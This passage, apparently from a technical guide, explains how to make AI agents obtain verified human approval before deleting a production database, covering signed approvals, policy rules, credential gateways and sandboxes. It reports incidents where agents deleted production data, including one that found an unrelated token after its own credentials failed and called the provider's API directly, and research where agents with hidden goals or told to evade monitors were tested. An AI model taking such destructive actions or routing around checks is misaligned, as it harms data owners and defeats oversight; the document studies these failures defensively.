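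AWS's guidance on human review describes three ways to wait for a reviewer's decision. The one that best suits `orders-prod` uses Step Functions, AWS's service for running multi-step workflows. The workflow creates a task token, which identifies the paused step, and sends it to an approval application through a queue, an email or a web address. After the reviewer decides, the application calls `SendTaskSuccess` or `SendTaskFailure` with the token.

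The waiting step might look like this:

```json
"WaitForApproval": {
  "Type": "Task",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:states:::sns:publish.waitForTaskToken",
  "Parameters": {
    "TopicArn": "arn:aws:sns:eu-west-1:111122223333:approvals",
    "Message": {
      "call.$": "$.call",
      "token.$": "$$.Task.Token"
    }
  },
  "TimeoutSeconds": 3600,
  "ResultPath": "$.approval",
  "Catch": [{"ErrorEquals": ["States.ALL"], "Next": "Refuse"}],
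  "Next": "CheckAndDelete"
}
```

`TimeoutSeconds` ends the wait after an hour, and `Catch` sends both timeouts and rejections to a step that refuses the call. An organisation can add a step that asks a second reviewer before the call is refused, but AWS recommends a safe final fallback, usually blocking the operation.

`ResultPath` keeps the original call and stores the approval application's answer beside it. Without that line, the answer would replace the call, and the next step would act on the answer instead.

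The token identifies the paused step, not Tom. Anyone who has the token and permission to call `SendTaskSuccess` can approve the deletion, so the agent should have neither.

AWS's second pattern is for agents built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, an older service than AgentCore. With user confirmation, the agent pauses and gives the application the function's name and arguments for a yes or no. With return of control, the application receives the whole call and may change the arguments before running it. If it changes them after approval, it has to ask for approval again. AWS recommends this pattern mainly where the agent's user is also the approver, so it is a poor fit for sign-off by a second person.

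In the third pattern, for AgentCore, the wait runs as a background task that can last for hours. The agent must keep answering the platform's health checks, because AgentCore ends a session after 15 minutes without a response. The frozen call should therefore be in durable storage, not only in the agent's memory.

### Building the approval

If the gateway runs its own frozen copy of the call, the agent cannot change it. But under deny-and-retry, the agent sends the call again, so the gateway needs proof that the approval belongs to the new copy. Even a frozen call may pass through several programs before it runs, and the same proof protects it on the way.

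Suppose Tom rejects the original request because it skips the final snapshot. The agent asks again, this time keeping the snapshot, and Tom approves that version at 14:20. The gateway first puts the call in a standard form:

```json
{
  "action": "delete_database",
  "args": {
    "delete_automated_backups": true,
    "skip_final_snapshot": false
  },
  "requester": {"agent": "maintenance-agent", "for": "maria"},
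  "target": {"id": "db-4F7QX2", "name": "orders-prod"}
}
```

The next step is to hash this text, which means computing a short fingerprint from it. Changing `false` to `true` gives a different fingerprint, but so does adding a space or reordering the fields. The gateway therefore has to write equivalent calls identically. A published standard, RFC 8785, sets rules for doing this with JSON.

The standard form should also spell out default values. RDS deletes a database's automated backups along with the database unless the call says otherwise, so the form should state this for Tom to see and approve. The target's ID prevents the approval from applying to a later database with the same name, just as the `uid` in the Kubernetes approval record does for a later object.

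The approval service then signs the hash together with the details of the approval:

```
h        = SHA-256(standard form of the call)
approval = Sign(private key, {h, approver, issue time, expiry, nonce})
```

The nonce is a random number that the service uses for only one approval. Only the service holds the private key. The gateway has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If the two programs shared one secret instead, anyone who broke into the gateway could forge approvals.

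Before running the call, the gateway checks that:

1. The approval service's signature is valid.
2. The hash of the call it is about to run equals `h`.
3. The approver may approve this action and isn't the requester.
4. The approval hasn't expired.
5. The current policy and the state of the database still permit the deletion.
6. Nobody has used the nonce. The gateway marks it as used in the same step.

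The nonce comes last so that a refusal for another reason doesn't waste Tom's approval.

McGuinness's AuthZEN approval profile, the draft that standardises deny-and-retry, allows a similar hash at an earlier stage, to show that an approval request matches the denial that led to it. However, it recommends putting the full details in a signed token and comparing them field by field, so that two companies' programs don't have to produce identical text. The comparison covers all properties of the action, so it includes the snapshot setting if the gateway puts it there and not in the context.

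Both versions leave out the field that names the agent acting for a user. If the subject of the request is Maria, a request from another of her agents would also match. The draft therefore requires the approval record to identify the requester and the calling program separately.

### Checking the approval in Rego

OPA can check everything in that list except the nonce, if the gateway supplies the facts. These rules extend the complete policy for the maintenance agent. They assume the approval is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed data.

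```rego
approval := claims if {
    [valid, _, claims] := io.jwt.decode_verify(
        input.runtimeContext.approval_token,
        {
            "cert": data.approval_service.public_key,
            "alg": "ES256",
            "iss": "approval-service",
            "aud": "database-gateway",
        },
    )
    valid
}

approved if {
    approval.call_hash == input.runtimeContext.call_hash
    approval.approver in data.database_owners
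    approval.approver != input.runtimeContext.requester
    approval.exp - approval.iat <= 1800
}

# Replaces the earlier hold rule for removal tools
outcomes contains hold if {
    input.tool.name in removal_tools
    not test_copy
    not approved
}

outcomes contains allow if {
    input.tool.name in removal_tools
    approved
}
```

`io.jwt.decode_verify` checks the signature, the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. The last line of `approved` also rejects a token that has no expiry time or lasts longer than 30 minutes. The gateway must compute `call_hash` itself from the call it is about to run, because an agent that could supply this value would copy it from the token.

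If the gateway doesn't supply the name of the engineer who set the task, the "not equal" comparison is undefined, so `approved` fails and the call waits again.

### Using an approval once

The rules above would accept the same token at 14:30 and again at 14:31, so the approval store has to record the first use. If the store is a database, the gateway can check and mark the nonce with one command:

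```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET    used = true
WHERE  nonce = :nonce
  AND  used = false
  AND  revoked = false
  AND  expires_at > now();
```

The gateway runs the deletion if the command changes one row and refuses if it changes none. When two copies of the call arrive together, the store handles one update first, and the second changes no rows because `used` is already true. All gateways have to use the same store and must refuse the call if they can't reach it.

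The gateway should mark the approval as used before it sends the deletion. If it crashes between the two steps, the database survives and Tom has to approve again. If it sent the deletion first, a crash could leave the approval usable after the deletion had gone through. Dogwood's single-use rule has this weakness because it counts an approval as used only after the tool responds.

Marking the nonce doesn't stop the gateway's software from automatically resending the deletion if the database service is slow to reply. Millstone and colleagues therefore also require an idempotency key (an identifier that lets the receiving service discard repeats) or an equivalent safeguard. If the service doesn't support such keys, the organisation can turn off automatic retries and have the gateway check what happened to the database before anyone tries again.

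### Checking again before the call runs

Tom's approval shows that he agreed to the deletion at 14:20, but the deletion may no longer be acceptable at 14:40. Suppose the legal team marks `orders-prod` as `must_keep` at 14:25. The signature is still valid and the hash still matches, because neither the approval nor the call has changed. Only a new evaluation of the Rego policy will stop the deletion, because its `must_keep` denial overrides the approval.

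The gateway should also recheck the facts that Tom relied on. If he approved because no application had connected for 41 days, and one connects at 14:30, the gateway should hold the call again and show him the change. Only some changes should cancel the approval, because disk usage and similar readings change constantly, and no deletion would ever run if every change cancelled it.

A short gap remains between the last check and the deletion. The organisation can reduce the risk by blocking new connections to the database, then checking it, then deleting it.

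When a new evaluation fails, McGuinness's draft has the policy engine return a reason, so the agent can choose whether to ask for approval again, retry or stop. The table applies these reasons to Tom's approval. Every row except the repeated deletion assumes the approval hasn't been used.

| Call sent with Tom's approval | Result | Reason in the draft | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
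| 14:25, same deletion but without the final snapshot | Refused, the hash differs | `out_of_scope` | Request a new approval |
| 14:30, deletion exactly as approved | Runs | | |
| 14:31, the same deletion again | Refused, the nonce is used | No specific reason | Request a new approval |
| 14:40, after the legal team's change | Refused by policy | `policy_denied` | Stop |
| 14:51, deletion exactly as approved | Refused, too late | `approval_expired` | Request a new approval |
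| Any time, with an altered approval | Refused, the signature fails | `approval_unverifiable` | Stop |

### Who approved

The signature proves only that the approval service issued the approval, so the service still has to verify that Tom gave it. He should sign in under his own account, and the service should check that he is currently a database owner. If the request reaches him by email, the link should open a sign-in page instead of approving the action on the first click, because mail scanners open links automatically and Tom might forward the message.

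McGuinness requires the service to check that each approver is eligible, including under rules against self-approval and conflicts of interest. An answer from an ineligible person doesn't count unless the organisation's policy allows the exception and records it.

The service also needs reliable information about the requester. Otherwise, an agent working for Maria could claim to work for someone else, and Maria could then approve her own task. McGuinness therefore requires the service to verify the whole chain, from the agent to the person it acts for, using the caller's credentials or a trusted issuer. The agent's own statement is useful only for the log.

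### What the approver sees

Tom can't judge the deletion from a message such as "The agent wants to clean up unused storage." He needs the operation and its effect, and the approval service should take these from the frozen call and its own lookups:

```
Delete database       orders-prod (production)
Final snapshot        kept
Automated backups     deleted
Last connection       41 days ago
Requested by          maintenance-agent, for Maria
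Effect                only the final snapshot will remain

Agent's explanation (not verified):
"This is an unused copy of the orders data."
```

AWS recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, its possible consequences, and the agent's reasoning and data sources. The reasoning can help Tom understand why the agent proposed deleting the database. But an agent that has read planted text may confidently give a false explanation, so the page should show the reasoning separately from the verified facts. It should also display all arguments as plain text so that the agent can't use formatting to make part of an argument look like a message from the approval service.

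The service should build this page from the same standard form that it hashes. If the page came from a separate description, Tom could read about one database and sign the hash of a call that deletes another. Storing a copy of the page with the approval would let an auditor later check what Tom saw.

### Conditions for a safe hold

Millstone and colleagues require a complete stored copy of a held call and a protected channel for the answer before the call can run. The system must also authenticate the approver and check that they are authorised to decide. Each held call ends as approved, rejected or expired, and whichever result comes first is final. If two rules hold the same call but name different approvers or deadlines, the system must combine them in one fixed way or refuse the call. These conditions make the hold safe, but they can't ensure that anyone answers.

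The code released with the paper meets only some of them. It computes an identifier for each held call from the agent, the HTTP method, the path, the body and the policy version. It leaves out the headers and the query parameters, which are the settings after the question mark in a web address. With a database service that takes its settings there, these two calls would get the same identifier:

```
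DELETE /databases/orders-prod?skip_final_snapshot=false
DELETE /databases/orders-prod?skip_final_snapshot=true
```

A reviewer who saw only the stored part couldn't tell whether the deletion kept a snapshot. The released code also doesn't record a timeout as final or cancel a held call when the policy changes. These gaps can't cause a wrong deletion in the released version, because it never sends an approved call to the backend, but they would be a serious problem if a developer added that step without fixing them. According to the paper, Redpanda's production system stores complete calls and durable decisions, but the paper's tests don't cover that system.

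### Standards for approval requests

The oldest relevant standard, the OpenID Foundation's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), lets a program ask for a person's approval on that person's own device. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes an agent sending a CIBA request that contains a hint identifying the approver, the access the agent wants, a time limit and a message for the approver. For `orders-prod`, the gateway should send the request instead and write the message from the frozen call.

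In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026) propose that the service receiving the agent's call should write and sign the description of the operation. Any description from the agent is only advisory. The agent passes the signed challenge to a client program but can't alter it without breaking the signature. The client presents it to an authorization server, which finds the right approver and issues a token for that operation. The authorization server may narrow the scope of the challenge but can't broaden it.

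The token and the challenge carry the same transaction number, and the service must reject the token for any other operation. In the paper's payment example, the challenge is valid for 5 minutes and the token for 2. The paper recommends single use for high-impact operations, and the service must keep a record to enforce this. The approving party can be an automated policy, so an organisation that wants human sign-off has to configure the server to require a person.

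*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) takes a broader approach and applies existing standards to agents. *User-Mediated Credential Delivery* (2026), a response to that draft, says it uses CIBA for human approval. The response objects that the user only approves, while the credential still travels through automated channels that the agent or its platform controls. Approval binding makes this less serious, because an intercepted credential would work only for the approved call.

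*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, 2026) proposes recording the user's original intent along with the permitted actions. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu and Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent.

All the drafts in the table except McGuinness's profile were submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody renews or replaces it.

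| Draft by | What it covers | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McGuinness | Requesting approval after a denial | Official draft of an OpenID working group |
| Rosomakho and colleagues | A signed challenge and a token for one operation | Individual draft, expires on 27 December |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Existing standards applied to agents | Adopted by an IETF working group and replaced by the group's own draft |
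| Liu | The user's intent and permitted actions | Individual draft, due to expire on 17 September |
| Liu and Xue | A combination of OAuth extensions | Individual draft from July |

McGuinness's profile has the most visible support. The OpenID Foundation announced on 15 June 2026 that the profile had been approved as a working group draft, and the group plans further review and tests between different products. The Authorization API it builds on is further along. *Notice of vote to approve proposed Authorization API 1 final specification* (Jordan, 2025) gives 6 January 2026 as the closing date for the vote on making the API final.

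An organisation that needs sign-off for `orders-prod` before these drafts are stable will have to use its own request format. If it stores each approval's subject, action, resource and expiry as separate fields, as McGuinness's draft does, it can replace that format later without redesigning the approval store.

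## Calls that never reach the check

Tom's signed approval protects `orders-prod` only if every deletion has to pass the gateway that checks it. If the maintenance agent finds a working password in a configuration file, it can delete the database without anyone's approval. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that every request pass the check, whatever route it takes. Anderson's second requirement was the same, and Millstone and colleagues make it a condition of the guarantees they prove for their boundary.

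An open route can cost more than its share of the traffic. The earlier formula for harmful calls stopped assumed that the rule applied to every call. Let *m* be the share of harmful calls that reach the check, and *q* the share of stopped calls that the agent then completes by another route:

```
harmful stopped = N × p × m × s × r × (1 − q)
```

With 10 harmful calls a day, the original rule (*s* = 0.9) and a reviewer who rejects 80% of what they should, the results are:

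| Harmful calls that reach the check | Stopped calls that succeed another way | Harmful calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 7.2 |
| 90% | 0% | 6.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 100% | 0 |

As with the approval label in Kubernetes, the agent doesn't have to be malicious for *q* to be high.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and its backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said customers lost reservations and new sign-ups.

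According to a blog post on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when its own credentials failed. It searched for others and found a token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete production storage. Plushcap's summary of Railway's version of events agrees that the token was on the local machine and covered the whole account. The agent sent a web request directly to Railway's API, and Abdelwahab reproduces the command for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

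| Check | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A sign-off rule at an MCP gateway | No, the request went straight to the API |
| A token limited to managing domains | Yes |
| A gateway that holds the only credential able to delete | Yes |
| A shell tool that denies commands it can't classify | Yes, if the agent had no other way to send web requests |
| Delayed deletion at the provider | No, but PocketOS could have undone it |

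Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

### What has to be true

The gateway should hold the credential for the database, and the agent should hold only a login for the gateway. Millstone and colleagues keep the credential behind the boundary even after an approval, so neither the agent nor the approver ever receives it. A call that avoids the gateway then arrives without permission. On AWS, the organisation can enforce this with a deny statement:

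```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyTheGatewayDeletesDatabases",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/approval-gateway"
    }
  }
}
```

This is much easier than listing every route an agent might take, because IAM only has to check whether the caller has the gateway's role. The marks that AWS adds to MCP requests identify only one route. The statement also stops Tom from deleting a database by hand, so the organisation may want an emergency role that no agent can use. Backups, deletion protection and database logins need similar statements. Logins need one because IAM doesn't check the commands that a program sends to the database after it connects.

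General tools such as the shell are the next gap. The organisation has to break them down into specific operations or deny them. The AI SDK can remove forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it, which it describes as defence in depth, but Millstone and colleagues point out that a hidden tool still needs a check for as long as the agent can call it. They add that MCP also carries requests other than tool calls, and that their released proxy doesn't cover these.

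An approved program can also do more than its arguments suggest, as with `python3 setup.py`, so something has to contain it while it runs. Finally, the agent must not be able to edit the policy, the approval records or the code that enforces them.

The organisation can find routes that nobody thought of by comparing the cloud platform's log of deletions with the gateway's log. A deletion that appears only in the cloud platform's log went around the gateway. This comparison reveals a route only after a database has been deleted through it, but the first database found this way may well be a test copy.

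### How well a boundary works when nothing gets around it

In the experiment by Millstone and colleagues, a boundary cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the conditions were favourable because agents in the protected trials could reach the simulated applications only through the proxy. The 3,621 trials covered 71 tasks and four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the main comparison, every agent's prompt contained the same six data-handling rules, and only the boundary differed.

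Many of the tasks were variants of one another, so the researchers also compared matched trials and gave each of the 35 groups of related scenarios equal weight. This reduced the estimated benefit from 57.4 to 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The lower estimate is the better one to quote, and it is still very large.

The details show why the position of the check matters. Without the boundary, the six rules made agents much more discreet in their answers but hardly changed what they did:

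| | No rules, no boundary | Rules only | Rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the agent's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |

The last row is the closest to deleting `orders-prod`. The researchers also tried having a second model review the agent's messages after its tools had run. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, 58.6% of those trials still failed, because reviewing messages can't reverse a change the tools have already made.

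The share of tasks fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but much of that drop was intended. The policy denied 10 of the 71 tasks and held 2, and the scoring counted all 12 as work the agent should have completed. Agents with the boundary fulfilled about 73% of the other 59. Completions that were both safe and useful rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, though the gain in the matched comparison was smaller, at 21.8 points. When a second model judged the same trials, that matched gain was 19.1 points.

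Only five of the tasks were ordinary requests that the policy should not have interfered with, so the results can't show how often such a boundary would disrupt normal work.

The experiment also did not test durable human approval. For the two held tasks, it checked only that the proxy sent nothing to the application, so it did not measure how reliably the system handles a long wait for a person's decision.

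### Parsing the command

The AI SDK runs its approval check when the model calls a tool directly, so a shell tool can carry a deletion past the rule for `delete_database`. Its documentation recommends translating the shell command into the name and arguments of the specific operation, then applying the rule that already covers that operation. For the maintenance agent, this might be:

```ts
const shellApproval = opaPolicy({
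  client,
  path: 'agent/call/decision',
  toInput: ({ toolCall, runtimeContext }) => {
    const { command } = toolCall.input as { command: string };
    const call = parseCommand(command);
    return {
      tool: { name: call?.name ?? 'unrecognised_command' },
      args: call?.args ?? {},
      runtimeContext,
    };
  },
});
```

The organisation has to write the function `parseCommand`, which would accept a short list of exact command forms and return nothing for the rest. The complete Rego policy already denies any tool it doesn't name, so it denies `unrecognised_command` too.

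| Shell command | Translated call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `aws rds describe-db-instances` | `list_databases` | Allow |
| `aws rds delete-db-instance` for `orders-prod` | `delete_database` | Hold |
| `python3 setup.py` | None | Deny |

The AI SDK's own sample is looser. It splits the command at each space and treats the first word as the program, so it produces a name and arguments for any text. A shell command can contain several commands or compute its arguments as it runs, and then the first word is a poor guide to its effect. The documentation tells developers to deny anything they can't reduce to one clean command, but the sample leaves that to the policy.

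Strict parsing adds little overhead and checks a command before it runs. But it makes the shell far less useful, because a coding agent constantly runs scripts that no parser can classify, so the organisation might as well remove the shell and provide separate tools. Parsing also does nothing about side effects, as the AI SDK documentation acknowledges. For programs that may do more than their input describes, the documentation recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

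### Scripts that can't touch the host

Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, removes a script's access to the machine and allows it only selected operations. AWS released it as open-source software on 4 May 2026, according to Freestone's *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security* (2026).

The agent writes its script in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to files or the operating system. The script can act on the machine only through operations that Rex supplies, such as opening, reading or writing a file. Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy before running it. If the policy doesn't permit the operation, the script gets an error and the operation doesn't run.

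AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* gives an example of a policy that permits only opening and reading files. A script tries to write a file and then read it back. Rex refuses the first step and names the forbidden action and the file. Once an administrator adds the two missing permissions, the same script completes.

Cedar checks each operation when the script attempts it, so Rex can work without predicting what a command will do. A script that loops over 1,000 files triggers 1,000 checks.

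The agent also must not be able to change or replace the policy. In Trusted Remote Execution's *Remote Execution via SSM*, the service owner puts the policy into a document in AWS Systems Manager (SSM), which sends commands to servers. The agent supplies only a script. IAM controls which documents the agent may use, so one agent could use a read-only document and another could use one that permits writing.

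The sample document inserts the agent's script as text into an ordinary shell command that saves the script to a file. If the shell interpreted any of that text as a command, the command would run outside Rex, with no Cedar check. An administrator should fix this weakness before using the document, by passing the script in a form that the shell can't interpret.

Human sign-off could fit naturally into another design from Trusted Remote Execution, in which the service owner's system reviews a script and its policy together and signs them as one bundle. The server rejects any bundle without a valid signature. If Tom reviews the script and policy, he approves the exact program and limits. But the signature remains valid after the first run, so the organisation would have to add an expiry time and a record of use, as with any other approval.

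Without such a bundle, Rex can only permit or refuse an operation, so sign-off has to follow the deny-and-retry pattern. The agent must also rewrite its Python and shell scripts in Rhai, and it must have no ordinary shell on the same server. For `orders-prod`, if the service owner permits no operation that can contact the cloud platform, no script can delete the database, whatever credentials are on the machine.

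### Running the command before deciding

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, avoid both the parsing and the new language. Tether runs the agent's actual command in a disposable copy of the machine's file system, observes its effects, and keeps them only if the policy agrees. The researchers, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, describe these steps:

1. Tether puts a temporary layer over the file system. The program can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
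2. Tether records the program's requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading.
4. The policy engine checks those actions.
5. If the policy permits them, Tether applies the changes to the real machine and the proxy forwards the requests. If not, Tether discards everything.

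An approved script can no longer take hidden actions without a check. If `python3 setup.py` deletes a protected file, the deletion happens only in the temporary layer, and the policy engine receives it as a deletion.

Tether also puts a label on each file and carries it along when a program copies the file. With the order Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, a simplified version of the rules is:

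```
copy a to b:  label(b) = max(label(a), label(folder of b))
upload a:     allow if label(a) = Public
```

Suppose an agent uploads a public report, then overwrites the report with a sensitive list of servers and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second. It would still refuse if the agent had passed the list through several intermediate files.

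Dogwood can't easily do this, because it keeps a history of calls but no labels. A rule has to describe each chain of copies separately. With *m* ways to copy a file and chains of up to *k* copies, Sistla and colleagues calculate that this takes *m* + *m*² + ... + *m*ᵏ patterns. For three ways to copy and chains of up to four copies, that is 120 patterns. If the agent uses a general shell tool, each past event is only the text of a command, so the rules can't connect one copy to the next.

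### Tether's results

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent runs from two sets of tasks. In MonitoringBenchHonest, agents do system administration on 88 Linux setups. LinuxArena has more than 340 software engineering tasks in 10 simulated production environments. In the harmful runs, the agent had a hidden second goal, and a run counted as blocked if Tether stopped it.

| | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked by mistake |
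|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

The 100% covers only attacks that Tether can model. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database operations, which the tracing doesn't follow in detail, and purely semantic attacks, such as an agent writing bad code into a file it is allowed to edit. Runs that need someone or something to judge their content made up 28.2% of the first set and 22.1% of the second. A stricter policy blocking all background processes and database connections could intercept many of the other excluded runs, but it would also block legitimate database work.

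The false-positive rates may also be understated, because the researchers wrote the policy with a language model's help and refined it on the benchmark's own runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless runs. An organisation with a new policy and different work should expect more mistakes at first.

When harmful runs are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate means that most blocks are mistakes. If 10 out of 1,000 runs were harmful, Tether would block those 10 and about 50 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be wrong. It would still be reasonable to ask a person about some of these harmless runs. In 50 of the 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file that its task didn't mention. Another 17 came from commands that open secret files incidentally, such as a search through every file.

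On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode with its default rules blocked 91.6% of the harmful ones and 9.7% of the harmless ones. Given Tether's policy as text, it blocked 89.2% and 3.5%. It missed attacks inside scripts, because nothing in the command revealed them. The comparison favours Tether, since it includes only runs that Tether can model, and a language model may do better on the semantic attacks that Tether can't detect.

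The researchers also told an agent to get around Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed gaps in the tracing. That is encouraging, but the test had only 10 tasks, and the researchers presumably thought the first version was sound too.

Tether can discard a change to a file, but nobody can test-run the deletion of `orders-prod` at the cloud provider. Tether has to hold that request at its proxy and decide whether to send it, as any gateway would. The prototype decrypts HTTPS traffic only for the simulated services in its tests, so with a real cloud platform it could identify where a request was going but not whether the request listed databases or deleted one.

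Tether doesn't yet wait for a person either, though Sistla and colleagues suggest that it could ask for a decision on some actions it now refuses. That would help the reviewer, who could see which files a script had changed before deciding whether to keep the changes. After a long wait, Tether would probably have to run the command again, because the real files might have changed in the meantime.

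| | AI SDK parsing | Trusted Remote Execution | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the check happens | Before the command runs | Before each operation | After a trial run, before the effects become real |
| What the agent can run | Commands the parser recognises | Rhai scripts | Most Linux programs |
| Hidden side effects | Not caught | Refused unless the policy permits them | Caught if the tracing covers them |
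| Can it wait for a person? | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Deleting `orders-prod` through the cloud API | Held, if the parser recognises it | Impossible if no permitted operation can reach the API | Blocked only by blocking the whole service |

If a maintenance agent has a limited job, giving it a few specific tools and no shell is simpler than any of these options. If it must run scripts on servers, Rex is the stricter choice. Tether suits coding agents, which have to run programs that nobody has seen before, but it is a research prototype, and its tracing slowed the experiments considerably. With any of these options, the organisation should keep the deny statement in IAM, since it still applies if the sandbox has a gap.

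### Two other losses

An agent can destroy a database without calling the cloud platform's API. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed its database, and that backups saved only part of the data. He blames unrestricted permissions. The article's tags include "migration" and Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure, so the agent probably connected directly to the database with a login that worked in production.

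If so, a rule against deleting the database server would not have applied, because only the server's contents were lost. Giving the agent a login that worked only on the test database would have prevented the loss. A gateway that held the production login could also have looked up the target in an inventory and paused the migration, even if the agent had misidentified its environment.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season after someone gave it access to the production server. The details call for some caution, since the title includes "reportedly". If the agent deleted the files directly on the server, its access to that machine served as the credential, and neither an MCP gateway nor cloud IAM would have checked the deletion. A Rex policy that let the agent read the footage but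 not delete it would have blocked the deletion, provided the agent had no other access to the server. Tether could have discarded the deletion before it reached the real files if its policy listed the footage as protected.

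## Checking that the rules say what was meant

A check that no call can avoid still enforces only the rule that somebody wrote, and a valid rule can express the wrong demand. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, a tool that examines agent workflows before anyone runs them, give sample policies that include one for "Deploy approval":

```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

Under the paper's definition, this rule requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. An agent that deploys first and gets approval an hour later has complied. Applied to `orders-prod`, the rule would let the agent delete the database before Tom approves the deletion. Yet the rule compiles, and a reader who sees "deploy" next to "approve" could easily accept it, much as someone accepted the permits in AWS's banking tutorial that should have been forbids.

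### Tests and replay

A unit test covers only a request that its author thought of. If whoever wrote the deployment rule believes that approval may come after deployment, their test will allow it too. It is better for someone else to write the tests, working from the English requirements rather than the code.

The tests need checking as well. One way is to delete a rule and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests don't check that rule. Deleting the hold rule for databases makes three of the Rego policy's eight tests fail.

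Replay runs new rules over a record of past calls to show how those rules would have handled them. Like the AI SDK's shadow mode, it blocks nothing, but because it uses old records, no agent has to run unprotected during the trial.

In *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) caught a reversed rule by checking it against recorded runs. A simulated telecom company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. A language model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. In runs where an unprotected agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded the tool that reconnects a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. *NOMOS* therefore recommends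 repairing the link between a rule and one tool instead of discarding the whole rule.

Replaying recorded actions is much better at finding rules that block normal work than rules that allow too much. If no agent has ever tried to delete a production database, replay won't show that a rule requiring human sign-off for it is missing.

### Asking about every possible request

Formal analysis asks whether any request at all could get past the approval rule. For the running example, the question is:

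```
∃x:  allow(x) ∧ delete(x) ∧ ¬test(x) ∧ ¬approved(x)
```

Suppose a policy must block any request to delete a database, other than a test copy, unless someone has approved it. A formula can describe a request that the policy allows but that breaks this requirement. A solver is a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. If it finds some, they form a counterexample, a concrete request that the policy wrongly allows. If it proves that none exist, the policy meets the requirement for every request that the formula can describe.

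Take the earlier pair of Cedar permits, one for approved deletions and one for the maintenance agent's use of all database tools. For a deletion request, the formula becomes:

```
(approved ∨ agent) ∧ ¬test ∧ ¬approved
  =  agent ∧ ¬test ∧ ¬approved
```

This can be true, so the solver would return something like:

```
principal:    maintenance-agent
action:       delete_database
database:     orders-prod
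environment:  production
approval:     none
```

Now add a rule that forbids deletion unless the database is a test copy or someone has approved it:

```
(approved ∨ agent) ∧ (test ∨ approved) ∧ ¬test ∧ ¬approved
```

The second bracket is true only if one of two facts is true, but the rest of the formula makes both false, so no request can satisfy the formula. A team can keep the earlier counterexample as a unit test, which will fail if somebody later removes the forbid rule.

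Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, use Cedar's own tool for such questions, a symbolic compiler that translates policies into formulas for a solver. It can decide whether one policy permits only requests that another also permits, whether two policies permit exactly the same requests, and whether a policy permits anything. The demand can therefore be a Cedar policy too:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete_database", resource)
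when { context.environment == "test" || context.approval == "valid" };
```

The compiler checks that the deployed policy permits no deletion that this one forbids. This policy is used only for that check. In the paper's example, a music-sharing app, the researchers removed a rule against downloading embargoed tracks, and the compiler returned a request in which a producer who isn't in the band downloads one.

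A policy that denies everything also stays under the ceiling. Vatsa and colleagues therefore add floors, which are requests that the policy must permit. For `orders-prod`, a floor could be any approved request from the maintenance agent to delete a database that the company isn't required to keep.

### Why Rego is harder to analyse

Cedar has no loops and can't call other programs, and a schema fixes the type of every field. The compiler can therefore turn a policy into a formula that a solver can handle. Rego can loop over data of any size, parse text and fetch web pages while it evaluates a rule. The deletion policy calls a function that verifies a signature, and a solver can't realistically work out which tokens would pass that check.

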